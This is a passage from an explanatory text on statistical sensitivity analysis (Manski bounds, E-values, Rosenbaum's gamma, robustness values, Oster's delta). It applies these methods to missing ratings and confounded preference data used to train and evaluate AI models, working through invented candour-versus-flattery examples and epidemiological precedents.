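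With the company's 30-point limit, the range was 54 to 66 per cent. Adding a 95 per cent margin for sampling error at each end widens it to 50.5 to 69.5 per cent, so the low end is only just a majority. The largest difference between the two groups at which the company's claim still holds falls from 50 points to about 32.

### When unhappy users answer at different rates

Ratings of products and services have the same problem, because whether people leave a rating often depends on what the rating would be. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, calculate bounds on the average rating in this case. On a scale from 1 to 5, there is one unknown for each rating, which is the number of silent customers who would have given that rating for every customer who did. None of the five unknowns can be negative, and together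 they must account for all the silent customers. The method finds the combinations that meet these conditions and give the lowest and highest average rating. Because the average and the conditions are weighted sums of the unknowns, each search is a linear programme, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. With no other information, the average is lowest if every silent customer would have given a 1 and highest if every silent customer would have given a 5, as in Manski's bounds.

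Chen and colleagues narrow the range with a language model. A company usually has the transcript of a conversation even when the customer left no rating, and the model can use it to judge whether, say, the problem was solved. The judgement can be inaccurate. The method assumes only that, among equally satisfied customers with the same recorded characteristics, the judgement is unrelated to whether they left a rating. Chen and colleagues call a judgement that meets this assumption a weak shadow variable.

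To see how this helps, take an invented set of 1,000 conversations in which users can give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down:

| | Judged solved | Judged unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 48 | 12 |
| Thumbs-down | 36 | 84 |
| No rating | 516 | 304 |

Only a third of the ratings are positive, and the worst-case range for the share of satisfied users is 6 to 88 per cent. Let *a* be the number of silent satisfied users for every thumbs-up, and *b* the number of silent dissatisfied users for every thumbs-down. Under the assumption, the same *a* and *b* apply in both columns:

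48*a* + 36*b* = 516

12*a* + 84*b* = 304

The only solution is *a* = 9 and *b* = 2.33. The 60 thumbs-up therefore represent 600 satisfied users, and the share is 60 per cent. With five possible ratings and a yes-or-no judgement, there would be two equations for five unknowns, which would narrow the range but not to a single value.

The assumption cannot be tested directly from the data, and it may well be false. For example, people whose problem was solved might close the window without leaving a rating, while equally satisfied people with an unsolved problem stay and leave one. Chen and colleagues therefore add a sensitivity parameter that limits how much the odds of staying silent can vary with the judgement among equally satisfied users. In the invented example, letting those odds differ from the group's average by a factor of up to 1.1 turns 60 per cent into a range of 56 to 64 per cent.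 A factor of 1.5 gives 41 to 76, and a factor of 2 gives 14 to 88, which is hardly more informative than having no judgements at all.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the Chinese retailer JD.com, which human annotators had rated from 1 to 5. To decide which ratings to hide, they had language models play customers with various personalities and estimate how likely each was to leave a rating. The ranges averaged 2.05 points wide without the transcript judgements and 0.23 points wide with them. Yes-or-no questions about whether the problem was solved produced the narrowest ranges, averaging 0.16. Asking the model to imitate the individual customer worked less well than asking it to act as a neutral auditor, and was more likely to pick up traits that affect whether the customer responds. Because the customers' decisions not to leave a rating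 were simulated, the experiment does not show whether real customers satisfy the assumption.

Bounds of this kind also need their own way of calculating sampling error, because the bootstrap, which analysts often use, can fail here. The bootstrap repeats a calculation on many samples drawn with replacement from the original data, and a small change in the data can switch the linear programme to a different solution. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, an upper confidence limit meant to hold 90 per cent of the time held only 82 per cent. Repeating the calculation on much smaller samples, drawn without replacement, brought the figure close to 90 per cent.

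### Skipped comparisons, thumbs and responses nobody rated

Manski's bounds apply unchanged to skipped comparisons, provided that the developer recorded the skips. If the company had kept only the 800 completed comparisons, it could calculate the 60 per cent but not the range. The company can also ask the raters who skipped to answer. If 120 of the 200 do so and 54 of them choose candour, the worst-case range shrinks to between 53.4 and 61.4 per cent, and the majority for candour no longer depends on any assumption about the 80 who still have not answered.

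Chen and colleagues' method could be adapted by having an automated judge compare the two answers in every pair, including the skipped ones. Among raters with the same preference, the judge's verdict would have to be unrelated to whether a rater skips the pair. That is doubtful, because raters probably skip close calls and the verdict may partly reflect how close a pair is. This adaptation would be new. Dominitz and Manski found no published machine-learning work that used weak assumptions to put bounds on missing data.

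Thumbs ratings are much sparser than comparisons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) followed 372 users of a chat tool for software developers over nine weeks and counted about 200 thumbs ratings in some 36,000 turns, or 0.6 per cent. Without assumptions about the unrated turns, the possible share of satisfactory turns would span more than 99 percentage points. Assuming that users who gave no rating resemble those who did is not attractive either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analyses thumbs ratings of Anthropic's Claude models, cautions that people may click mainly after very good or very bad interactions.

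It would also be wrong to count silence as dislike. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of satisfied users, who often copy text from an answer to a factual question but rarely do so in casual conversation. A developer who treats every reply without feedback as a failure reports the worst-case lower bound as if it were the estimate. Transcript judgements are probably the most promising way to narrow the range for data this sparse, although the result would depend heavily on the assumption behind them.

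Some responses have no ratings because raters never saw anything like them. For such a type of response, the missing fraction is 100 per cent, so the share of raters who would approve of it could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. If a tenth of a system's output is of an unseen type, and raters approve of 60 per cent of the rest, overall approval is between 54 and 64 per cent. An automated judge can score the unseen responses, but the equations above require at least a few human ratings of the same type to connect its scores to people's preferences.

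*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) warns that the data may not determine a ranking if raters had no chance of seeing some pairs. Developers can prevent this by choosing some pairs at random, but only for responses the system already produces when they collect the comparisons.

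## How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Worst-case bounds on the effect of a treatment always include zero, so on their own they can never show that candour changes what people do. These bounds allow for any possibility, but critics of a study usually suspect a hidden confounder. For example, the candid answers may also have been longer, or the people who received them may have been easier to please. A tipping-point measure gives the strength a hidden confounder would need to account for the whole result.

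### The Cornfield condition

In the studies of the 1950s, smokers had about nine times the lung-cancer risk of non-smokers. Suppose that smoking was harmless and a gene explained the whole difference. Each group's cancer rate would then depend only on the share of its members who carried the gene. The gene would produce the largest difference in risk if only carriers got lung cancer, because the ratio of the cancer rates would then equal the ratio of the carrier shares. If 45 per cent of smokers and 5 per cent of non-smokers carried the gene, smokers would have nine times the risk. If non-carriers also got lung cancer, at a tenth of the carriers' rate, the same shares would produce a ratio of only 3.5. So a gene that explained a ninefold risk would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, which is the Cornfield condition.

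Zwahlen (2009), in *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality*, adds that heavy smokers had about 60 times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. For the gene to explain this difference, at most one non-smoker in 60 could carry it, even if every heavy smoker did. Cornfield and his co-authors argued that nobody could suggest such a factor and that finding one later seemed very unlikely.

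The gene would also have to multiply the risk of lung cancer by at least nine, because a group's cancer rate must lie between the rate for non-carriers and the rate for carriers.

A confounder can meet both conditions and still be too weak to explain the observed risk ratio. One large study found a ratio of 10.73 for smoking. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, calculated that a gene that was 10.73 times as common among smokers and multiplied the risk by 10.73 could produce a ratio of at most 5.63. Smoking would still have to nearly double the risk to account for the rest.

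### The bounding factor and the E-value

Ding and VanderWeele's calculation uses two numbers. RR1 measures how unevenly the confounder is spread between the groups. It is the largest ratio between how common any level of the confounder is in the treated group and how common that level is in the untreated group. RR2 measures how much the confounder matters for the outcome. It is the largest ratio between the chances of the outcome at any two levels of the confounder, within either group. The most that the confounder can inflate the observed ratio is

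bounding factor = RR1 × RR2 / (RR1 + RR2 − 1)

and the true ratio is at least the observed ratio divided by this factor.

*Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) applies the bounding factor to a study of infant feeding. Babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of a respiratory infection as babies fed only breast milk (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 8.7). The study adjusted for family income and the mother's education, among other things, but not for smoking. If smoking were twice as common among mothers who used formula and multiplied the baby's risk by up to four, the bounding factor would be 2 × 4 / 5 = 1.6. Formula feeding would then still multiply the risk by at least 3.9 / 1.6 = 2.4.

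The bound assumes the worst case, in which every mother who uses formula smokes. Half of the breastfeeding mothers then smoke too, because smoking is twice as common in the first group. If a baby whose mother doesn't smoke has a risk of 1, the formula-fed babies have a risk of 4 and the breastfed babies have an average risk of 2.5, so the bias is 4 divided by 2.5, or 1.6. If 40 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other smoked, the bias would be only 1.38, and with 4 and 2 per cent it would be 1.06. VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, advise against relying on the bound when the confounder is known to be rare, because the bound is far too pessimistic in that case.

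To explain away the infant-feeding result completely, a confounder would need a bounding factor of at least 3.9. Many combinations of RR1 and RR2 would achieve this. The E-value is the combination in which the two are equal. Setting both to E gives E² / (2E − 1) = RR, where RR is the observed risk ratio, and solving for E gives

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For the infant-feeding study, the E-value is 7.26. A confounder that was 7.26 times as common among mothers who use formula and multiplied the risk of death by 7.26 could be just strong enough to explain the result. If one of the two links is weaker, the other must be stronger. A confounder only five times as common would have to multiply the risk by about 14. By the Cornfield condition, one less than 3.9 times as common could not explain the result, however much it raised the risk.

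VanderWeele and Ding recommend also reporting the E-value for the confidence limit nearest to 1. Here that limit is 1.8 and its E-value is 3.0, so a much weaker confounder could make the interval include "no effect". For smoking and lung cancer, the E-value is 20.95 for the estimate and 15.52 for the confidence limit.

A large sample can make an association statistically secure even when a hidden confounder could easily explain it, so a smaller p-value does not always come with a larger E-value. In one study, breastfed children had 0.80 times the risk of leukaemia, with a p-value below 0.001. In another, women who had breastfed for 6 to 12 months had half the odds of ovarian cancer, with a p-value of 0.006. The first association is less likely to be due to chance, but its E-value is 1.8, compared with 3.4 for the second. (For a ratio below 1, the formula uses its inverse.)

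### Applying the E-value to ratings of single responses

The formula applies unchanged to data in which people approve or disapprove of one response at a time. Suppose a log records whether each answer was candid and whether the user approved, but not the text of the answer. Users approved of 60 per cent of the candid answers and 40 per cent of the others. The ratio of the approval rates is 1.5, so the E-value is 1.5 + √(1.5 × 0.5) = 2.37.

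A critic suspects that the candid answers were longer. Suppose that long answers were twice as common among the candid ones, and that users were up to 1.6 times as likely to approve of a long answer. The bounding factor is 2 × 1.6 / 2.6 = 1.23, so the true ratio is at least 1.22, and at least about 9 points of the 20-point lead would remain. A length effect this strong could account for more than half of the lead but not all of it.

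Length is a confounder here only if something else, such as the topic of the question, made answers both candid and long. If candour made the answers longer, the extra length is part of its effect, and the developer should not remove it.

With 500 ratings of each kind of answer, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio would be 1.32 to 1.71, and the E-value for the lower limit would be 1.97. A developer may also want to know how strong a hidden cause would have to be to bring the ratio down to 1.2, rather than all the way to 1. For this, *Conducting sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding in observational studies using E-values* (Linden, Mathur and VanderWeele, 2020) divides the observed ratio by the target before using the formula. Here that gives 1.25, with an E-value of 1.81.

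Statistical software often reports odds ratios, which can mislead here because approval is much more common than death from a respiratory infection. The odds of approval are 60 to 40 for candid answers and 40 to 60 for the others, so the odds ratio is 2.25. Putting 2.25 into the formula gives an E-value of 3.93, which makes the result look much more robust than it is. For outcomes with a frequency between 15 and 85 per cent, Linden and colleagues first take the square root of the odds ratio, which in this example gives exactly the risk ratio of 1.5. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, warns that such conversions can be problematic and derives bounds for odds ratios directly.

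The E-value also depends on which outcome the developer counts. If users approved of 90 per cent of candid answers and 80 per cent of the others, the ratio of approvals would be 1.13 and its E-value 1.5. But users would disapprove of the other answers twice as often, and a ratio of 2 has an E-value of 3.41. Both calculations are correct, but the first measures how much a confounder would have to raise approval, and the second how much it would have to lower disapproval. A developer who reports only the larger number may overstate how robust the result is.

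Candid answers probably differ from others in features such as detail, formatting and accuracy, as well as length. The E-value still holds for a group of confounders, but RR2 then compares the most attractive combination of features with the least attractive one, so large values are more plausible. VanderWeele and colleagues give the example of death rates among people who differ in age, income, health and country. A fivefold difference between the best and worst combinations would be quite plausible, and they suggest that it may then be time to look for better data.

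### Why paired comparisons need another tool

In the candour example, raters compared a candid answer with a flattering one and preferred the candid one 480 times out of 800. The resulting 60 per cent for candid answers and 40 per cent for flattering ones are not separate measurements, because each win for one answer is a loss for the other. They therefore can't be treated as two approval rates to give an E-value of 2.37 again. When a candid answer is long, its length raises its own chance of winning and lowers the flattering answer's, but the bounding factor leaves out the second effect.

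An invented example shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose raters ignore candour and always pick the longer answer, tossing a coin if the two are equally long. Candid answers are long 70 per cent of the time and flattering ones 30 per cent of the time, independently of each other. Out of 100 pairs, 49 have a long candid answer and a short flattering one, and raters pick the candid answer in all of them. In another 42 the answers are equally long, and raters pick the candid one in half. In the remaining 9 they pick the flattering one. Raters therefore pick candid answers 70 times and flattering ones 30, a ratio of 2.33.

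Long answers are 2.33 times as common among candid answers, and length multiplies an answer's chance of winning by at most 4.33. These two numbers give a bounding factor of 1.78. The analyst would conclude that candour multiplies the chance of winning by at least 1.31, although it has no effect.

### Rosenbaum's gamma

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a measure that suits pairs. In its home field, a researcher might match each smoker with a non-smoker of the same age and occupation, then look at the pairs in which exactly one of the two got lung cancer. If smoking is harmless and there is no hidden confounder, the one with cancer should be the smoker in half of these pairs. A hidden gene could tilt the balance. Gamma is the largest factor by which the odds of being the smoker can differ between two people who look alike on everything the researcher recorded. A gamma of 1 means no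 hidden confounding. With a gamma of 2, the one with cancer could be the smoker in up to two thirds of the pairs even though smoking is harmless. In general,

largest share that confounding can explain = gamma / (1 + gamma)

If the one with cancer were the smoker in 90 pairs out of 100, only a gamma of 9 or more could explain it.

A preference comparison is already a pair, in which the candid answer corresponds to the smoker and the rater's choice to the cancer. Suppose each rater in the candour example saw a different pair of answers. The claim that needs testing is that the candid answers won because they were candid; the simpler claim that most raters prefer the candid answer does not need this test. If candour makes no difference, something else about the texts decides each winner, and gamma is the upper limit on the odds that the answer with this other advantage is also the candid one.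 The candid answers won by 480 to 320, so a gamma of 480/320 = 1.5 is enough to explain the whole lead.

Chance lowers the tipping point. The table gives the largest expected share of wins that confounding alone could produce for candid answers, and the probability that, at that share, they would win at least 480 of the 800 comparisons.

| Gamma | Largest expected share of wins | Probability of 480 or more wins |
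|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | less than 1 in 10 million |
| 1.2 | 54.5% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1.33 | 57.1% | about 1 in 20 |
| 1.5 | 60% | about 1 in 2 |

The result stops being statistically significant at the usual one-sided 5 per cent level when gamma reaches about 1.33. That is a modest amount of confounding, in which the answer with the other advantage would be the candid one in 57 pairs out of 100 instead of 50.

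These figures assume that the hidden factor settles every choice. A factor that only influences choices would have to coincide with candour more often. For example, suppose the candid answer is the longer one in two thirds of the pairs, and raters care only about length but don't always notice it. To produce a 60 per cent win rate for candour, the longer answer would have to win 80 per cent of the time (⅔ × 80% + ⅓ × 20% = 60%). To reach the gamma of 1.33, it would have to win 71 per cent of the time. A developer who kept the texts can check how often the candid answer is longer and how often the longer answer wins, although candour would account for part of the second figure.

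The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, is closely related to Rosenbaum's. Rosenbaum's model compares the odds of treatment for two people who differ in the hidden factor, while the marginal model compares one person's odds with the odds for everybody who has the same recorded characteristics. Suppose half of all similar users get a candid assistant. A marginal limit of 2 lets any one user's chance range from one third to two thirds. The odds at those extremes are 1 to 2 and 2 to 1, a factor of 4 apart, so the equivalent gamma is 4. Readers who mistake one parameter for the other can badly misjudge how much confounding an analyst has allowed for. Dalal and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2025), in *Partial Identification of Causal Effects for Endogenous Continuous Treatments*, recommend Rosenbaum's model for testing how a result would stand up to any hidden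 confounder. They consider the marginal model more informative when the analyst has a particular confounder in mind and knows something about it, such as how common it is.

Dalal and Tchetgen Tchetgen also extend both models to treatments that come in degrees, by letting the limit on the odds grow with the difference in dose. They used data on 6,616 American children to study whether second-hand smoke raises blood lead levels. Even when the bounds allowed for strong confounding, they stayed close to the ordinary estimate at low exposures, but they widened at high exposures. The same approach might suit features such as answer length, which a yes-or-no treatment describes poorly.

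### The robustness value for regressions

Developers often have ratings on a scale and recorded features such as length and topic. They can fit a linear regression to estimate how much higher candid answers score than other answers with the same recorded features. A hidden confounder could still bias the estimate.

Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, measure the strength of such a confounder by how much leftover variation it explains in the treatment (which answers are candid) and in the outcome (the ratings). For the treatment, this is the variation that remains after accounting for the recorded features. For the outcome, it is the variation that remains after accounting for both the features and the treatment. The robustness value is the share of the leftover variation that a confounder would have to explain in both the treatment and the outcome to bring the estimate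 to zero. It depends only on the t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) and the degrees of freedom (roughly the number of observations minus the number of quantities estimated), both of which researchers normally publish.

f = |t| / √(degrees of freedom)

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

The second line follows from the bias formula. A confounder that explains a share R of each leftover reduces the estimate to zero when R / √(1 − R) = f, and solving for R gives the robustness value.

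Suppose that a regression of ratings on candour has a t-value of 5 and 800 degrees of freedom. Then f is 0.177 and the robustness value is 16 per cent. A confounder that explained less than 16 per cent of the leftover variation in both candour and ratings could not bring the estimate to zero. Explaining about 10 per cent of each would be enough to make the estimate lose significance at the two-sided 5 per cent level. Cinelli and Hazlett also recommend reporting an extreme case, in which the confounder explains all the leftover variation in ratings. It would then need to explain only 3 per cent of the leftover variation in candour to bring the estimate to zero.

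Their example is a survey of refugees from Darfur, in western Sudan, which asked whether people injured in attacks on their villages were more or less willing to make peace. The injured were more in favour of peace, with a t-value of 4.18. Hazlett argued that, within a village, the attackers had little idea whom they were hitting, though they singled out women for sexual violence. A sceptic might reply that people who lived in the centre of a village were injured more often and also held different views. The robustness value was 13.9 per cent for the estimate itself and 7.6 per cent for its statistical significance. The researcher needs to know something about the villages and the attacks to judge whether living near the centre could explain that much.

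The same t-value can be much less reassuring in a large data set. With a t-value of 5 and 80,000 degrees of freedom, the robustness value falls from 16 to 1.8 per cent, because the effect must be tiny if so many observations produce a t-value of only 5. Preference data sets can be very large, so their developers will find many statistically significant effects that even a weak confounder could have produced.

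Several confounders together can bias an estimate no more than a single one that explains as much as the whole group. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett point out in *sensemakr*, a guide to a free software package, that the group can include non-linear effects, and even a recorded feature that the analyst put into the regression in the wrong form. For instance, if raters prefer answers of medium length but the regression assumes that longer is always better, the omitted non-linear effect of length counts as a hidden confounder.

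The formulas apply to linear regression, but reward models are usually neural networks fitted to data on which of two responses was preferred. Cinelli and colleagues describe a later extension of the approach to models that do not assume a fixed functional form.

### Which measure suits which data

The right measure depends mainly on how the developer collected the judgements.

| Data | Measure | What the analyst needs | Result in the illustrations |
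|---|---|---|---|
| Approval or disapproval of single responses | E-value | Approval rate for each kind of response | 2.37 |
| Choices between two responses | Rosenbaum's gamma | Number of wins for each kind | 1.5 |
| Ratings on a scale, with recorded features | Robustness value | t-value and degrees of freedom | 16% |
| Usage logs in which different users got different systems | Marginal sensitivity model | Each user's estimated chance of getting each system | A limit of 2 allows chances from 1/3 to 2/3 |

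The results are on different scales, so a developer can't rank them. The E-value of 2.37 and the gamma of 1.5 both come from a 60–40 split, but the E-value describes two links measured as ratios of probabilities, while gamma describes one link measured as a ratio of odds. *A First Course in Causal Inference* recommends Cornfield-type methods such as the E-value mainly for yes-or-no outcomes measured as risk ratios. Linden and colleagues offer an approximate conversion for ratings on a scale, but a developer who has already fitted a regression can get the robustness value with fewer approximations.

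These alignment examples are illustrations, not published results. Ranking many systems would require more than the measures in the table. An analyst could calculate gamma for each pair, but in a fitted Bradley-Terry model, a bias in one pair's comparisons also changes the scores of systems outside that pair.

All of these measures also need many separate comparisons between candid and flattering texts. If all 800 raters had judged the same two answers, the data would contain only one comparison, and adding raters could not distinguish a preference for candour from a preference for any other difference between the answers. A milder version of this problem occurs when candour is a property of a whole system. Suppose the 800 ratings are split evenly across eight systems, four of them candid. If one of the candid systems is also more accurate, its accuracy affects 100 ratings. *Omitted variable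 bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) adapts the robustness value to treatments that apply to whole groups, using the average outcome in each group. With eight systems, there would be only eight averages, however many ratings the developer collected.

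## Judging whether such a violation is plausible

In the candour example, confounding could explain the candid answers' lead once gamma reached 1.33. Whether that should worry the company depends on how strong confounders tend to be in this kind of data. In a medical example from VanderWeele and colleagues, an E-value of 2 is more reassuring in a study of deaths from all causes than in a study of suicide, because several known factors multiply the risk of suicide by five or even ten.

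### Comparing a hidden confounder with measured ones

Analysts usually start by comparing a possible hidden confounder with those they have measured, which is called benchmarking. In the Darfur survey, Cinelli and Hazlett chose gender as the benchmark because the attackers singled out women. They calculated that if a hidden confounder were as strongly related to injury and attitudes as gender, the estimated effect of injury would fall from 0.097 to 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. If it were three times as strong, the estimate would fall to 0.030. A sceptic who attributes the whole effect to living near the centre of a village therefore has to argue that location mattered more than three times as much as gender.

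*Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) suggests listing the strongest associations between the measured factors and the outcome. It cautions that these associations vary between populations and depend on which other factors the analysis includes.

Economists compare the hidden factors with all the measured ones together. In 2005 Joseph Altonji, Todd Elder and Christopher Taber studied whether American Catholic schools made pupils more likely to finish high school, or whether pupils from the families who chose them would have finished anyway. They found that to explain the whole effect, hidden differences between the families would have to be about three and a half times as strongly related to the choice of school as the measured differences were.

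Emily Oster turned this comparison into a routine calculation in 2019. Her delta is the strength that the hidden factors would need, relative to the measured ones, to bring the estimate to zero. A simple approximation is

delta = (estimate with controls / fall in estimate) × (rise in explained variation / variation left to explain)

Suppose candid answers score 1 point higher than others in a regression that explains 5 per cent of the variation in ratings. Controlling for length and topic lowers the difference to 0.6 points and raises the explained variation to 25 per cent. Oster's rule of thumb is that hidden factors could raise the explained variation by up to 30 per cent of its current value, here to 32.5 per cent. Delta is then (0.6 / 0.4) × (20 / 7.5) = 4, well above the usual threshold of 1. But if hidden factors could explain all the remaining variation, delta would be only 0.4.

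Oster chose the 30 per cent rule because about 90 per cent of the results from randomised studies in her sample passed it. Those studies did not involve preference data. A developer could instead set the limit by having raters score the same answers twice. If the two sets of scores correlated at 0.6, about 40 per cent of the variation would be noise that no hidden factor could explain. The limit would then be 60 per cent, delta would be 0.86, and the result would fail the test.

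A threshold of 1 also assumes that the hidden factors matter no more than the measured ones. That is reasonable when researchers deliberately measured the most important factors. But conversation logs tend to record whatever a computer can count, such as words and bullet points. Accuracy and tact are harder to measure and may matter more. If they do, even a delta of 3 would not be very reassuring.

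### Negative controls and small experiments

A negative control is a comparison in which the treatment cannot have an effect, so any difference must come from something else. In 2006 Lisa Jackson and colleagues used one to study flu vaccination in older Americans. Vaccinated people were 44 per cent less likely to die than unvaccinated people during the flu season, but they were 61 per cent less likely to die before the season began, when the vaccine could not have helped. Healthier people were evidently more likely to get vaccinated.

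Suppose, for example, that one system wrote all the candid answers in the preference data and another wrote all the flattering ones. The company shows 800 raters the two systems' answers to arithmetic questions, which offer little scope for flattery. If the candid system wins 55 per cent of these comparisons, its odds of winning are 1.22 to 1 for reasons other than candour. If those reasons help it equally with requests for feedback, removing their effect lowers its odds there from 1.5 to 1.23, and its win rate from 60 per cent to 55.

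That last assumption may be wrong. The candid system might be better at arithmetic, which would be irrelevant to feedback on a business plan. It might also have a warmer tone that raters notice only when they ask for feedback, in which case the arithmetic questions would not reveal the problem.

A small experiment measures confounding more directly. In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde tried to reproduce the results of a randomised trial of a job-training programme using the methods economists used when they had no trial. Many of the estimates were far off, and some had the wrong sign.

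In the earlier example, users chose their own assistant, and 70 per cent of those who chose the candid one returned, compared with 50 per cent of the others. Suppose the company now randomly assigns 400 other users, half to each assistant, and 64 per cent of those given the candid one return, compared with 56 per cent of the others. The gap is 8 points, with a margin of error of about 10, so confounding accounts for between 2 and 22 points of the original 20-point gap. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take about 4,000 users, and an experiment that large would make the original data largely unnecessary. Users who agree to random assignment may also differ from those who would rather choose. Carefully checking a small sample of labels can provide a similar estimate of labelling errors.

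### The dispute over E-values

By September 2021, the paper that introduced the term "E-value" had 1,431 citations, and several epidemiologists had objected to the measure. The critics agree that the E-value only transforms the observed risk ratio, so it contains no information about actual confounders. VanderWeele and colleagues accept this, but reply that much the same is true of p-values and that few people can do the conversion in their heads. If two studies both find a risk ratio of 1.18, with confidence intervals of 1.04 to 1.33 and 1.12 to 1.24, the E-values for the lower limits are 1.24 and 1.49, though many readers would treat the studies alike.

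Critics disagree about whether E-values make results look too strong or too weak. Ioannidis, Tan and Blum (2019), in *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies*, argued that even a large E-value may offer little reassurance, because dozens of weak confounders could together have the effect of a strong one. Sander Greenland objected in 2020 that a small E-value can be needlessly alarming. Unmeasured confounders are often related to variables already in the analysis, such as age and sex, which weakens the confounding that remains.

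Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, showed that both objections can be right. They used the records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study whether people who had taken anti-inflammatory painkillers were more likely to develop depression, anxiety or stress disorders after their diagnosis. They assumed that the 14 confounders in the records were the only ones, then left some out to see how the results changed.

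The risk ratio was 1.15 after adjusting for all 14 confounders and 1.24 after adjusting for none. The unadjusted ratio is only 7 per cent too high and has an E-value of 1.79. Yet one combination of the 14 confounders was 9.9 times as common among painkiller users as among other patients, and the riskiest combination carried 261 times the risk of the safest. With these two numbers, the bounding formula guarantees only that the true ratio is at least 0.13, which is almost uninformative. The actual bias was small because the extreme combinations were so rare. Adjusting for the five most influential confounders reduced it to less than 1 per cent, but the guaranteed minimum stayed below 1 until the analysis included 11 of the 14.

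VanderWeele and colleagues had already proposed a way round this problem, which is to judge only the strength of a rough version of the confounder, sorted into a few categories. Adjusting for the rough version may remove nearly all the bias. In their example, the full confounder has an infinitely strong link to the treatment and multiplies the risk of the outcome by up to 55.6. Sorting it into five categories lowers these strengths to 2.17 and 1.55, and adjusting for the five-category version brings the estimate to within 1 per cent of the true risk ratio. Sjölander and Greenland accept that this can work, but doubt that researchers can guess the strength of a simplified version of something they never measured.

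Both sides agree that the E-value is useful when the only concern is a single known confounder. Sjölander and Greenland think this is very uncommon in epidemiology. It is probably just as uncommon in preference data, where candid answers tend to differ from others in several ways at once. The objection about many confounders therefore holds, although a developer who suspects length in particular can still check it with an E-value. The objection that the E-value is only a transformation is correct but less damaging, because it applies equally to the tipping points for gamma and the robustness value, which also need outside evidence to interpret.

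Richard MacLehose and colleagues called it "unwarranted paranoia" to calculate E-values for confounders that nobody suspects. They argued that epidemiologists have no record of discovering an unsuspected confounder that completely refuted a plausible association. Preference learning is too young to have a comparable track record.

### How researchers use E-values

*Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies* (Blum, Tan and Ioannidis, 2020) found 516 E-values in 87 papers published up to the end of 2018. The median was 1.88 where a paper's researchers thought confounding had probably affected the result and 1.82 where they thought it had not, so the size of the E-value seems to have had little influence on their conclusions about confounding. Only 19 of the papers compared their E-values with the strength of confounders expected in their field.

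Some researchers use a fixed threshold instead. *Geotemporospatial and causal inferential epidemiological overview and survey of USA cannabis* describes 1.25 as the E-value typically required of a potentially causal effect. Any risk ratio above about 1.04 would meet that threshold. VanderWeele and Mathur point out that the papers introducing the E-value gave no such cut-offs.

Ioannidis and his co-authors also worried that an automatic calculation would give researchers an excuse not to think about confounding. In the survey, 52 of 69 comparable papers without E-values did not mention unmeasured confounding at all, which suggests that many researchers were already not thinking about it. VanderWeele and Mathur are more concerned that researchers may publish an E-value only if it is large. They recommend that journals require some form of sensitivity analysis in every observational study of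 causes.

Language models can now also automate the interpretation. Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, gave four models the details of four published medical studies and asked for Cornfield and E-value analyses. ChatGPT-5 mini, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro calculated all 11 E-values correctly without being given the formula, while DeepSeek V3 was off by up to 0.23. DeepSeek's answer for all 11 results was that confounding could "possibly" explain them. The other three models' answers ranged from "unlikely" for the largest E-values to "highly likely" for the smallest.

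All four models suggested sensible confounders, such as exposure to dust at work in a study of smoking and lung scarring. But Xiang and colleagues judged the models' conclusions mainly by whether they matched the size of the E-values, and did not check whether the models could estimate how strong the suggested confounders were. A fixed threshold would also have passed the E-value test.

### Users' aims as confounders

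Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a public data set from Anthropic to test how much a reward model is distorted when users' aims shape both their prompts and their preferences. In one part of the data set, people asked for help and chose the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the less harmful response. Another team had added synthetic labels for the response each group would have preferred on the other group's prompts.

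Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built training sets of 30,000 comparisons in which 50 to 100 per cent of prompts matched the rater's aim. At 50 per cent, the aim had no influence on the prompt. They gave every reward model the rater's aim as an input. The standard model simply added it to the text, while they penalised an "adversarial" model if its internal summary of the text revealed the aim. The table shows how often each model predicted the preferred response in new comparisons.

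| Training prompts that match the rater's aim | Standard model, matching prompts | Standard model, other prompts | Adversarial model, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.9% | 60.0% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 63.7% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 55.9% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 53.5% |

As the confounding got stronger, the standard model improved on matching prompts and got worse on mismatched ones. A developer who tested it only on prompts like those in the training data would have thought it was getting better. The adversarial model reduced the damage as long as the training data included some mismatched prompts, but without any it did little better than guessing.

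These percentages can be converted into sensitivity parameters. At 90 per cent, the odds of writing a request for help are 9 to 1 for people who want help and 1 to 9 for the other group. These odds differ by a factor of 81, while a gamma of 1.33 would undermine the candour result. At 100 per cent, as in the original data set, no finite gamma is large enough. Users' aims can therefore be a very strong confounder in opportunistically collected data.

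Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that better model designs cannot replace controlled data collection. They supplied the rater's aim in their experiment, but developers usually do not know it. They recommend assigning prompts and responses at random across a representative population, asking raters to explain their choices, and generating pairs of responses that differ in only one feature.

### Length, formatting and eloquence as benchmarks

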